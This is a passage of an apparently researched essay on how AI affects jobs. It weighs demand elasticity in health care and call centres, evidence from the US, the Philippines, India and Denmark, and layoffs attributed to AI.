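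The preference for human workers is strongest where the person is part of what the customer is buying. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which would lose most of its meaning without human effort and achievement. Chess supports this, since computers have beaten the best players for decades and people still follow human champions. But sport is unlikely to employ large numbers of people, because one match can entertain a hundred million viewers. A childminder or a waiter can look after only a few people at a time, so such work could provide far more jobs.

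Health care, teaching, social work and personal care employ about 30 million Americans, roughly a fifth of employees. Customers wouldn't insist on a person for all of that work, and the number of these jobs could grow or shrink. Thompson and colleagues point out that as people get richer, they spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment. Smith imagines a society so rich that people happily pay $300 for a haircut.

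Even a small share of such an economy could support many workers. If AI made the economy ten times as large and people spent 5 percent of their income on services they want from a human, that spending would equal half of today's total output. Workers' total pay is now about 60 percent of output, so nearly everyone could earn close to what they earn now, although the labour share would be tiny.

The calculation assumes that people with money want that much human company, and want it from many people, not just a few stars. If a small number of owners receive most of the income, they can use only so many restaurant meals and haircuts, so the jobs would depend on whether everyone else also had money to spend.

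## Why cheaper services may add jobs in health care and cut them in call centres

Hinton doesn't expect AI to cut jobs everywhere. In Geneva he distinguished health care from call centres, and in August 2026 he explained why at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. If doctors and nurses become much more efficient, he said, "society will simply consume more healthcare". According to The Current, he argued that demand for call centres is less elastic, so higher productivity there is more likely to reduce the number of workers.

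This part of Hinton's argument concerns AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. Industries have gone through this kind of change for two centuries, and it has sometimes created large numbers of jobs.

### How higher productivity can add jobs

The elasticity of demand for something is the percentage by which purchases rise when its price falls by 1 percent. If a 1 percent price cut leads people to buy 2 percent more, the elasticity is 2. Economists call demand elastic when the elasticity is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

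In *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist James Bessen shows why an elasticity of 1 is also the dividing line for employment. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor A, and let e be the elasticity.

1. Each unit of output now needs only 1/A as much labour.
2. If wages stay the same and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to 1/A of what it was.
3. Customers respond by buying A^e times as many units.
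4. Employment is the number of units multiplied by the labour in each, so it changes by a factor of A^e × 1/A, which is A^(e − 1).

Bessen derives this for small improvements. Applying it to large ones requires assuming that the elasticity stays constant as the price falls. The table gives the results for a doubling of productivity and for the tenfold rise implied by Hinton's remark that one person with an AI assistant will do the work of ten.

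| Elasticity | Employment if productivity doubles | Employment if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Down 50 percent | Down 90 percent |
| 0.3 | Down 38 percent | Down 80 percent |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 41 percent | Up 216 percent |

Faster progress in AI makes job gains and losses larger, but it doesn't change whether an industry gains or loses jobs. Fast progress alone is therefore not enough to show that an industry will lose jobs.

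The second step is the easiest to doubt. If labour is only half of an industry's costs, doubling productivity cuts the price by 25 percent, not 50. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 54 percent more, but each unit needs half the labour, so employment falls by 23 percent even though demand is elastic. This limit on price cuts matters for hospitals, which also pay for buildings, drugs and machines, but much less for call centres. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that labour can be up to 95 percent of a call centre's operating costs.

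More basically, cheaper services can add jobs only if each unit of service still needs some human work. If AI handles consultations from beginning to end, having more of them adds no work for doctors. Bessen leaves this case out of his model and says that demand no longer affects employment once machines have replaced people completely. He considered complete replacement rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had largely disappeared by 2010 because of automation.

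Hinton's exception for health care therefore holds only while health care needs people. In Geneva he also said that a superintelligence could do any intellectual job, which would include diagnosis. The two statements are consistent if the exception applies only before superintelligence or is based on the physical work of care.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen tested the idea on three American industries in which productivity grew quickly for a century or more. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, and the mills hired more people. In the twentieth century, productivity kept rising but employment fell. Mills weaving broad cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Employment in the main steel industry fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

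His explanation is that people eventually had enough cloth. In the early 1800s the average adult owned one set of clothing, as Bessen, in *Automation and jobs*, describes, so cheaper cloth met a large unmet want. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts mainly sold a few more curtains. He estimated how far the elasticity of demand fell in each industry:

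| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

By the rule above, doubling productivity would have more than doubled employment in cotton in 1810 and nearly halved it in 1995.

Bessen's exact figures are less reliable than the pattern they show. He got them by fitting a curve of an assumed shape to each industry's sales, and a smooth curve will fit almost any series that rises for a century and then levels off. Imports also displaced some jobs, and employment fell below his model's predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. The industry totals also don't show who had the jobs, and Britain's hand weavers sank into poverty while its cotton industry was growing.

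The elasticity of demand fell in all three of Bessen's industries as the product got cheaper, but Hinton talks about health care and call centres as though elasticity were a fixed property of each. In 2018 Bessen wrote that demand for health care and finance might also be highly elastic at first and then become saturated if AI cut costs quickly, so he limited his forecasts to the next 10 or 20 years.

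He also noted that the number of paralegals went up when law firms adopted software that searches documents for evidence, which goes against another of Hinton's forecasts.

### Support calls in the United States

Demand for support calls is probably inelastic, because callers usually pay nothing and are calling because something has gone wrong. Cutting the cost of answering calls doesn't give them more reasons to call. Improving the service can even reduce demand, because a customer whose problem is solved doesn't ring back. When the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant in 2024, it reported 25 percent fewer repeat enquiries. In health care, successful treatment often increases demand, since a patient who survives a heart attack will need a cardiologist for years.

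American employment figures mostly fit Hinton's prediction. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that the country had 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8 percent, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, updated in August 2026, projects that automation will shrink the occupation by another 5 percent by 2035. That is a loss of 141,800 jobs over ten years, only slightly more than the loss in the year to May 2025.

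The projection may well be too mild, but the one-year figure is also unreliable. It comes from an employer survey that pools answers from three years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026), so it is a poor guide to when a change happened. The Bureau's *Employed full time* series, which comes from a separate survey of households, shows different timing, with the number of full-time representatives falling by 10 percent in 2024, to 1.94 million, and then barely changing in 2025.

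AI isn't the only cause of job losses in call centres. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Business Support Services* series, which covers the industry that includes specialist call centres, shows that employment was already falling in 2022. It fell 3.0 percent that year, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November. The decline sped up to 6.4 percent in 2023 and 6.7 percent in 2024. Customers were switching to apps and websites, and companies were moving calls abroad. AI may explain why the decline sped up, but these figures can't separate its effect from those of the other causes.

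The number of non-supervisory workers at specialist telephone call centres has continued to fall, from 285,600 in November 2025 to 269,600 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Part of that 5.6 percent drop is seasonal. Call centres were adding four or five thousand people a month in the autumn of 2026, so the drop from November to November would probably be nearer 4 percent.

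### The Philippines and India

The best evidence against Hinton seems to come from the Philippines, which has more call-centre workers than any other country. Its contact centres and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks this shows that demand for calls is elastic after all. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that as AI makes the work cheaper, "companies are buying more of it, not less". He compared this to the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Slok thinks cheaper calls let companies serve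 more customers and open more channels.

He could be right about the number of calls. Many companies make their phone number hard to find and keep callers on hold because answering is expensive, and they might stop doing this if each call cost only a few cents to answer. But more calls would mean more jobs only if people, rather than AI, answered them.

His evidence about jobs is weaker. He says call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, but that figure matches employment in the whole outsourcing industry, which also does accounting, software and medical records. He also says unemployment fell from 9 percent in 2021 to about 5 percent in July 2026, but 2021 was during the pandemic. Outsourcing also employs only about one Filipino worker in 25, so even if it had cut a tenth of its jobs, national unemployment would have risen by less than half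 a percentage point.

The more serious problem is that the Philippines can gain jobs when calls move there, even if people make no more calls overall. Rogelberg reports that Filipino call-centre workers earn $243 to $1,948 a month, against an average of about $2,866 in the United States. AI may even help work to move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. Some of the jobs that appeared in Manila may therefore have moved there from America. Testing Slok's claim properly would require a worldwide count of calls and of the people who answer them.

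The industry has lowered its expectations. In 2022 its trade association, IBPAP, aimed for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In July 2026 IBPAP (2026) replaced this with a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million workers and $43.3 to $50.5 billion. The bottom of the range is below the 1.9 million people the industry employed in 2025. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes the result as growth without jobs and attributes it partly to automation and to clients who pay for results rather than hours of labour.

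The lower end of the new range fits that description. The industry earned about $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times, or roughly $21,000 per worker. At the bottom of the range, revenue would grow by 8 percent by 2028 while employment fell by nearly 3 percent. Even at the top, revenue would grow about twice as fast as employment. Revenue per worker would reach about $23,500 in both cases, though some of that increase would be inflation. The old target implied almost the same figure, about $23,600. The forecast was therefore cut because IBPAP expects less business than it had hoped for, not because it expects a bigger rise in revenue per worker than it had planned.

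AI could still be to blame for the lost business. If an American bank uses its own AI to answer calls it used to send to Cebu, the Philippine industry loses both the revenue and the jobs. If AI makes Filipino workers more productive, the gain might not show up fully in revenue per worker, because competition would lower the price of each call. The old target was also very ambitious. The Straits Times calculates that reaching it from 2025 would have taken growth of 9.6 percent a year, when the industry was growing 3.7 percent. The industry is also worried about laws American politicians have proposed to bring call centres home.

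Some losses may also be missing from the totals. Philippine law lets employers suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them ("floating status"). Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC suspended at least 1,500 call-centre workers this way. But former employees linked their job losses to a cancelled contract with the telephone company Verizon, not to AI. The 1,500 workers are also less than 0.1% of the workforce. In the same period, the company Concentrix announced a site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs.

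The evidence from India is more about costs than jobs. Ravindran and colleagues collected prices from industry guides and found that a human agent costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including office space and management, while a professionally managed voice AI costs 4 to 9. At the middle of each range, the human costs about twice as much, and the cheapest agents cost less than the most expensive AI. Their description of the human as four to five times as expensive is true only if you compare an expensive agent with a cheap AI. So companies already have a reason, though not an overwhelming one, to automate simple calls such as password resets and order enquiries.

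Ravindran and colleagues cite two conflicting forecasts from Gartner. Gartner expects AI agents to resolve 80 percent of common customer problems without human help by 2029. It also expects the cost of each problem that generative AI resolves to rise above $3 by 2030, more than many offshore workers cost, as AI companies stop subsidising their prices. AI prices have fallen steeply so far, which goes against the second forecast, but a company's bill also depends on how much computing each call uses.

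The closest their paper comes to an employment figure is that India's top IT firms added only 17 employees, net, in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. Those firms mostly write and maintain software, so the figure is weak evidence about call centres.

### Companies that cut, and companies that rehired

The clearest case of a company replacing support staff with AI is Salesforce, which sells business software, including AI agents for customer service. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it had cut about 4,000 support jobs, or 44 percent of the department, leaving roughly 5,000, because "I need less heads". He had a product to advertise, but the cut was real. If the department still handled the same number of problems, the rule predicts a cut of this size when productivity rises by 80 percent and demand doesn't respond.

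In early 2024 Klarna said that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats, the work of 700 full-time agents, and that customers were as satisfied as they had been with people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that concentrating on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that a customer could always reach one. In the summer of 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot would replace 45 customer service workers, but within weeks it apologised and offered them their jobs back. Their union said that calls had been increasing and that managers had been answering phones.

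Research by Gartner and another firm, Forrester, suggests that such reversals are common. Companies that focus only on cutting staff often hire for similar work again within a few years, according to CMSWire's *Anthropic finds customer service reps among jobs most vulnerable to AI*. They tend to overestimate the AI and underestimate how complicated customers' problems are. Ravindran and colleagues give an Indian example of a hard call, in which the customer raises several issues at once and switches between languages.

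None of this refutes Hinton's claim. Klarna brought back some people, but nothing like 700, and the reversals depended on the quality of AI in 2024 and 2025, which has since improved a great deal. The reversals do count against his statement in Geneva that AI can already do call-centre work as well as people, at least for complicated calls. A company's own report that its customers are satisfied is weak evidence, as Klarna's first announcement turned out to be.

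The best measurements are of AI that helps human agents. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and his colleagues followed more than 5,000 support agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and less experienced agents improved the most. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often.

A 15 percent productivity gain would reduce employment by 13 percent if the number of problems stayed the same, and by about 9 percent at a demand elasticity of 0.3. Other changes could hide a loss that small. For example, an outsourcing company that won 10 percent more contracts from abroad would keep all its staff. Total call-centre employment in the Philippines could grow for years through new contracts, until either the contracts stop coming or AI can solve the problems without an agent.

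### Health care is growing, but not because AI made it cheaper

Health care employment has grown, as Hinton would expect. The table compares parts of American health care with call centres, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts of non-supervisory workers. The counts are from different months, so small changes may be seasonal.

| Workplace | November 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
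| All health care | 16,253,400 | 16,526,000 | Up 1.7 percent |
| Hospitals | 5,296,500 | 5,406,500 | Up 2.1 percent |
| Home health care | 1,708,500 | 1,775,800 | Up 3.9 percent |
| Mental health practitioners' offices, except physicians' | 250,200 | 277,200 | Up 10.8 percent |
| Physicians' offices | 2,631,300 | 2,638,400 | Up 0.3 percent |
| Diagnostic imaging centres | 82,600 | 78,700 | Down 4.7 percent |
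| Telephone call centres | 285,600 | 269,600 | Down 5.6 percent |

Medical secretaries are a useful comparison because their work resembles that of other clerical staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists medical secretaries and assistants among 18 occupations that it expects AI to affect, yet their numbers are growing quickly. The Daily Herald reports that employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6 percent in the year to May 2025, and by as much the year before. So, as Hinton's argument implies, employment in jobs with similar tasks and equal exposure to AI can grow in one industry and shrink in others.

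But Hinton's explanation is right only if AI makes care cheaper and patients respond by using more of it. American health care has been getting more expensive, and it was adding jobs for decades before chatbots. The obvious cause is an aging population. The number of Americans aged 65 or over rose by about 3 percent between 2023 and 2024, to 61 million, and they use roughly two and a half times as much care per head as working-age adults. Higher incomes and new treatments also add to demand. All of these make people want more care even if its price doesn't fall.

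The best-known experiment on how patients respond to price gives Hinton little support. Between 1974 and 1982, RAND randomly assigned American families to insurance plans that charged them different shares of their medical bills. Families with free care used only a little more of it, and the usual estimate of the elasticity is about 0.2. At that elasticity, doubling the productivity of doctors and nurses would cut their jobs by 43 percent, a larger loss than in the call-centre example.

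That is probably too pessimistic. The experiment left out people over 61, who use the most care, and it changed what families paid but not the number of doctors. In much of health care, the limit is the wait for an appointment, not the price. If AI let a clinic see twice as many patients, people already on its waiting list would fill many of the places, even if nobody's bill changed. Hospitals found plenty of work for their radiologists as AI improved, and Hinton's remark that people always need more care fits a system with long queues quite well. But in most countries a government or an insurer would have to pay for the extra appointments, and it might prefer to keep the savings.

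Most of the growth has also been in places where AI has probably changed the work least. Hospitals, home care and mental health practitioners' offices accounted for three-quarters of the new jobs in the table. Physicians' offices, where AI now writes up many of the notes, hardly grew. Diagnostic imaging centres shrank, although they are small and some of their scans may have moved to hospitals. If cheaper care were creating the jobs, more of them should have appeared in physicians' offices and imaging centres.

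Home health and personal care aides are now the largest occupation in the United States, with 4.3 million workers. They wash people, dress them and help them out of bed, and a chatbot can't make them twice as productive. Hinton may well be right that health care will keep its jobs, but so far the reason seems to be the difficulty of automating physical work rather than elastic demand. That difficulty is also why he advises people to train as plumbers.

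## Jobs lost to AI so far

Call centres employ a small part of the workforce and were shrinking before ChatGPT appeared. If AI were already displacing people on a large scale, the losses should also appear in national employment figures, in layoffs, or in other occupations whose tasks AI does well. By December 2026 there was little sign of them in the national figures or in layoffs. Workers in their early twenties were doing noticeably worse in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

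### The national figures

Although US unemployment was low by historical standards in November 2026, at 4.0 percent, employers lost jobs that month. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported a net loss of 6,000 jobs from October, whereas analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Revisions also lowered the totals for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Health care added 17,000 jobs in November, so the rest of the economy lost 23,000.

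The unemployment rate counts as unemployed only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out someone who gives up after months of rejections. It fell in November because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. But too few people have left for this to be hiding mass unemployment. The American labour force is roughly 170 million people, so if a million more were looking for work without finding it, the rate would be about 4.6 percent. Many of those who left will have retired.

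Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described the labour market as "low hire, low fire". The pay data fit her view better, because hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. Employers desperate for workers would presumably have offered more.

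None of this separates the effect of AI from everything else that affects employment. A simple way to try is to compare workers by how exposed their occupations are to AI, meaning how much of the work it can do. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found that unemployment had risen slightly less since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). The comparison leaves out graduates who have never found a job, because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last one.

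### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026), or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.6 million people in an ordinary month (Newsroom America, *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September*, 2026). By this count, AI accounts for about one in 320 layoffs and dismissals.

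The real share is probably higher, because most layoffs are never publicly explained. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tallies announced cuts. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total at 43,994 in October and 75,321 in November. October's figure is less than 3 percent of the layoffs in a normal month, and nobody knows what reasons employers would give for the rest.

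AI's share of announced layoffs is also a poor estimate of its share of all layoffs. Companies cited AI for 21 percent of the cuts they announced from January to November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). If the same share applied to all layoffs, more than 300,000 people a month would be losing their jobs to AI. That should have pushed total layoffs up, but they have hardly changed. Announced cuts come mostly from big companies, which also use AI more.

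| What the figure counts | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI, Goldman's count | Monthly average, May 2023 to October 2026 | About 5,000 | Calculated from Lichtenberg |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, Challenger's count | May 2026 | 38,579 | Lichtenberg |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, Challenger's count | October 2026 | 1,265 | Lichtenberg |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, Challenger's count | November 2026 | 20,992 | CFi.CN |
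| All announced cuts | November 2026 | 75,321 | Blumenfeld |
| All layoffs and dismissals | September 2026 | 1.6 million | Newsroom America |
| All hires | September 2026 | 5.4 million | Newsroom America |

The monthly figures differed by a factor of thirty between May and October, far too much to reflect changes in what AI can do. They depend on when a handful of large companies choose to announce cuts. Announced cuts are also plans, and some will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, recently said it would use automation to reduce its product supply staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

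More companies are citing AI as the reason for job cuts. Challenger's count of cuts attributed to AI was 160 percent higher in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, although announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 percent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). In November, the companies citing AI included technology firms, insurers and makers of consumer products.

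Companies have good reasons to exaggerate AI's part in layoffs. According to a review of the research published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, investors and boards keep asking chief executives how they are using AI to save money. Blaming AI for layoffs sounds much better than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. For companies that sell AI, such as Salesforce, it also advertises their products. And some companies cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI does the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that bears his name, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

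Companies also have reasons not to disclose that AI has replaced workers. Doing so risks a fight with unions and customers, as Commonwealth Bank found. If a company instead doesn't fill the jobs of people who leave, it has nothing to announce. It can also cancel a contract with an outside supplier, which then lays off workers and gives a "lost client" as the reason.

Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically waited for economic downturns to make the layoffs that automation allows, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they do so again, the count of jobs lost to AI could stay low until the next recession and then leave out most of the losses, because employers would attribute them to the recession.

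Goldman has tried to avoid these problems by estimating AI's effect from employment statistics instead of company statements. As of June 2026, it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. That is twice the average monthly number of layoffs attributed to AI, but over a year it adds up to less than 0.1 percent of American jobs. The estimate depends on how those industries would have done without AI, which is hard to know for technology companies that hired heavily in 2021. In August, Goldman said the effects were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

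### How employment can fall without layoffs

Suppose an office has 100 junior employees, of whom 20 leave each year for promotions or other jobs. If AI lets it hire only 12 replacements, it will have 92 juniors a year later without having laid anyone off. This kind of cut mostly hurts people who don't have a job yet. If employers across the United States hired 1 percent fewer people, there would be 54,000 fewer hires a month, more than ten times the monthly average in Goldman's count of layoffs.

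*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI is eliminating jobs. The three Stanford economists published the first version in August 2025 and the latest a year later. They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a time. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in each group before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

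The study found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure of 19 percent combines these two changes. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would be if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

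Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left or lost their jobs also fell, at least as much as in other occupations. Pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its chatbot Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly use it for help. Employment of young workers fell where AI mostly did the tasks, but was flat or rising where it mostly helped, and experienced workers in those occupations gained slightly. Displacement would produce this pattern, and a general slowdown would not easily explain it. But conversations with one company's chatbot are an imperfect measure of how whole occupations use AI.

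Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the loss would be at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. The loss would be concentrated among young workers in those occupations, such as accounting.

### Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and firms that stop expanding usually stop hiring juniors first. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that higher rates explain the fall in hiring better than AI does. As Brookings summarises their work, job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT therefore can't have caused the start of the decline.

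In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why beginners in exposed jobs did so much worse than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. In the August version of their study, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points for young workers, with or without an adjustment for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly hit industries producing goods. It may therefore understate how much the 2022 increases hurt software firms and consultancies.

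The pandemic further complicates the timing. Exposed jobs were easier to do from home, so they held up well in 2020 while others disappeared. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones, rose about 13 points above its 2018 and 2019 level and then fell back. It had returned to that level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and then fell another 17 points. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the fall before ChatGPT's release but not the fall since.

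The most serious objection to the AI explanation is that exposed occupations employ far more graduates, and something else may have hurt young graduates in these years, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap of 18 points shrank to 9. In another version of their sample it shrank from 19 to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They point out that this adjustment might remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the data whether AI caused all of the gap, half of it or less.

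Some evidence favours AI over schooling as the explanation. The same split appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, grouped occupations by how much their exposure to AI rose as the technology improved. Between early 2023 and early 2026, employment of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the quarter of occupations where exposure rose most and grew by about 3 percent in the quarter where it rose least. For young people without a bachelor's degree, the fall was about 15 percent. If the cause were the quality of recent graduates, employment should not have fallen among non-graduates.

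Remote work may also explain the weaker hiring of juniors, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on the ADP records and found that AI exposure still predicted weaker hiring of juniors. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job advertisements, so the disagreement seems to come from the different data. It has not been resolved.

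The firms in the ADP sample are also larger than average, and the national gap may be much smaller. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers between 2022 and 2024 was only 2 points, and possibly zero, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial firms but differ for education, health care and government, where the survey shows young workers in the *most* exposed jobs doing better than the others by about 25 points. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of that. Some young people who would once have joined a bank or a software company may also have found office jobs in hospitals and schools instead, which is how economies have usually absorbed displaced workers.

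More recently, demand for office workers has picked up. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose from a low of 4.0 percent of all positions in December 2025 to 4.6 percent in October 2026, led by finance and professional services. AI can do many of the tasks in those fields. However, the hiring rate did not change. AI has made job advertisements very easy to write, and research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests that employers now post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

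### Programmers and writers

Hinton expects software projects to need very few people within a few years. So far, beginners have been affected most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has fallen substantially for early-career software developers, and Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among young technology workers has risen and is now above the rate for technology workers as a whole. Block, Snap and Atlassian cited AI as a reason for large layoffs in 2026.

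Another possible explanation for job losses among developers is a change in US tax law. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the cost of developing software all at once, which made programmers more expensive to employ just before ChatGPT arrived. Young developers' base pay also grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a while, which would be surprising if demand for young developers had collapsed. One possible reason is that firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which raised the average pay of those who remained.

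The gap for young workers barely changes when the three economists leave out computer occupations, so programmers don't account for the wider pattern. There is also no sign that firms are getting rid of experienced engineers in large numbers. Andrew Ng's remark that companies can't find enough skilled engineers is compatible with new graduates sending out hundreds of applications. A firm that hires no beginners now may have few experienced engineers in ten years, unless AI can do their work by then.

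Freelance writers felt the effect sooner, because clients hire them for one piece of work at a time and can stop at any point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform on which writing jobs fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites research that found a sharp drop in demand for freelance translation and writing, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. This is the kind of displacement Hinton described in Toronto in 2023, though freelance platforms are a very small part of the labour market.

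### Denmark, where researchers know who uses AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular firm uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked actual use by surveying workers with Denmark's national statistics office. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists, legal professionals and customer support staff, and 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Because every Dane has an identity number, Humlum and Vestergaard could link the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

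"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" compared changes in pay and hours after ChatGPT's release between people who used chatbots and similar people who didn't. The changes were roughly the same in both groups, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. The paper found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations it studied, or among people who used chatbots every day.

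Chatbots did change the work people do within their jobs. About 8 percent of users said that AI had given them new tasks, rising to about 17 percent where the employer promoted chatbots. People wrote drafts they wouldn't have attempted before, checked AI's output and worked out rules for using it. Most users (85 percent) put the time they saved into other parts of their job. The new tasks are reinstatement on a small scale, but they produced no extra paid hours. Some may not last, since people only need to check AI's work while it makes mistakes.

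Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to affect the average. Chatbots may not have caused the switches, because people who are keen to try a new tool may also be keen to change jobs.

In Denmark, as in the United States, employment of people early in their careers fell in occupations exposed to AI, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. If AI were replacing beginners, the firms that use it should have cut back more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't run the same test, because ADP hides the names of its client firms. They compare states instead and find the sharpest decline where people use Claude most, but those states may differ in many other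 ways.

The Danish result is strong evidence that chatbots had not displaced many workers by the end of 2024. Its main weakness is that it compares users with non-users, so it misses harm to both groups. An accountant whose clients start doing their own books with ChatGPT loses work whether or not she uses it herself. A firm may also stop hiring because it *expects* AI to be useful. The two groups are also not clearly separated, since about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to encourage it.

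The data are also old for such a fast-moving technology. AI can now complete far longer tasks than it could in 2024, and agents do whole pieces of work that a Danish office clerk using a chatbot then would have had to do step by step.

### The mix of occupations

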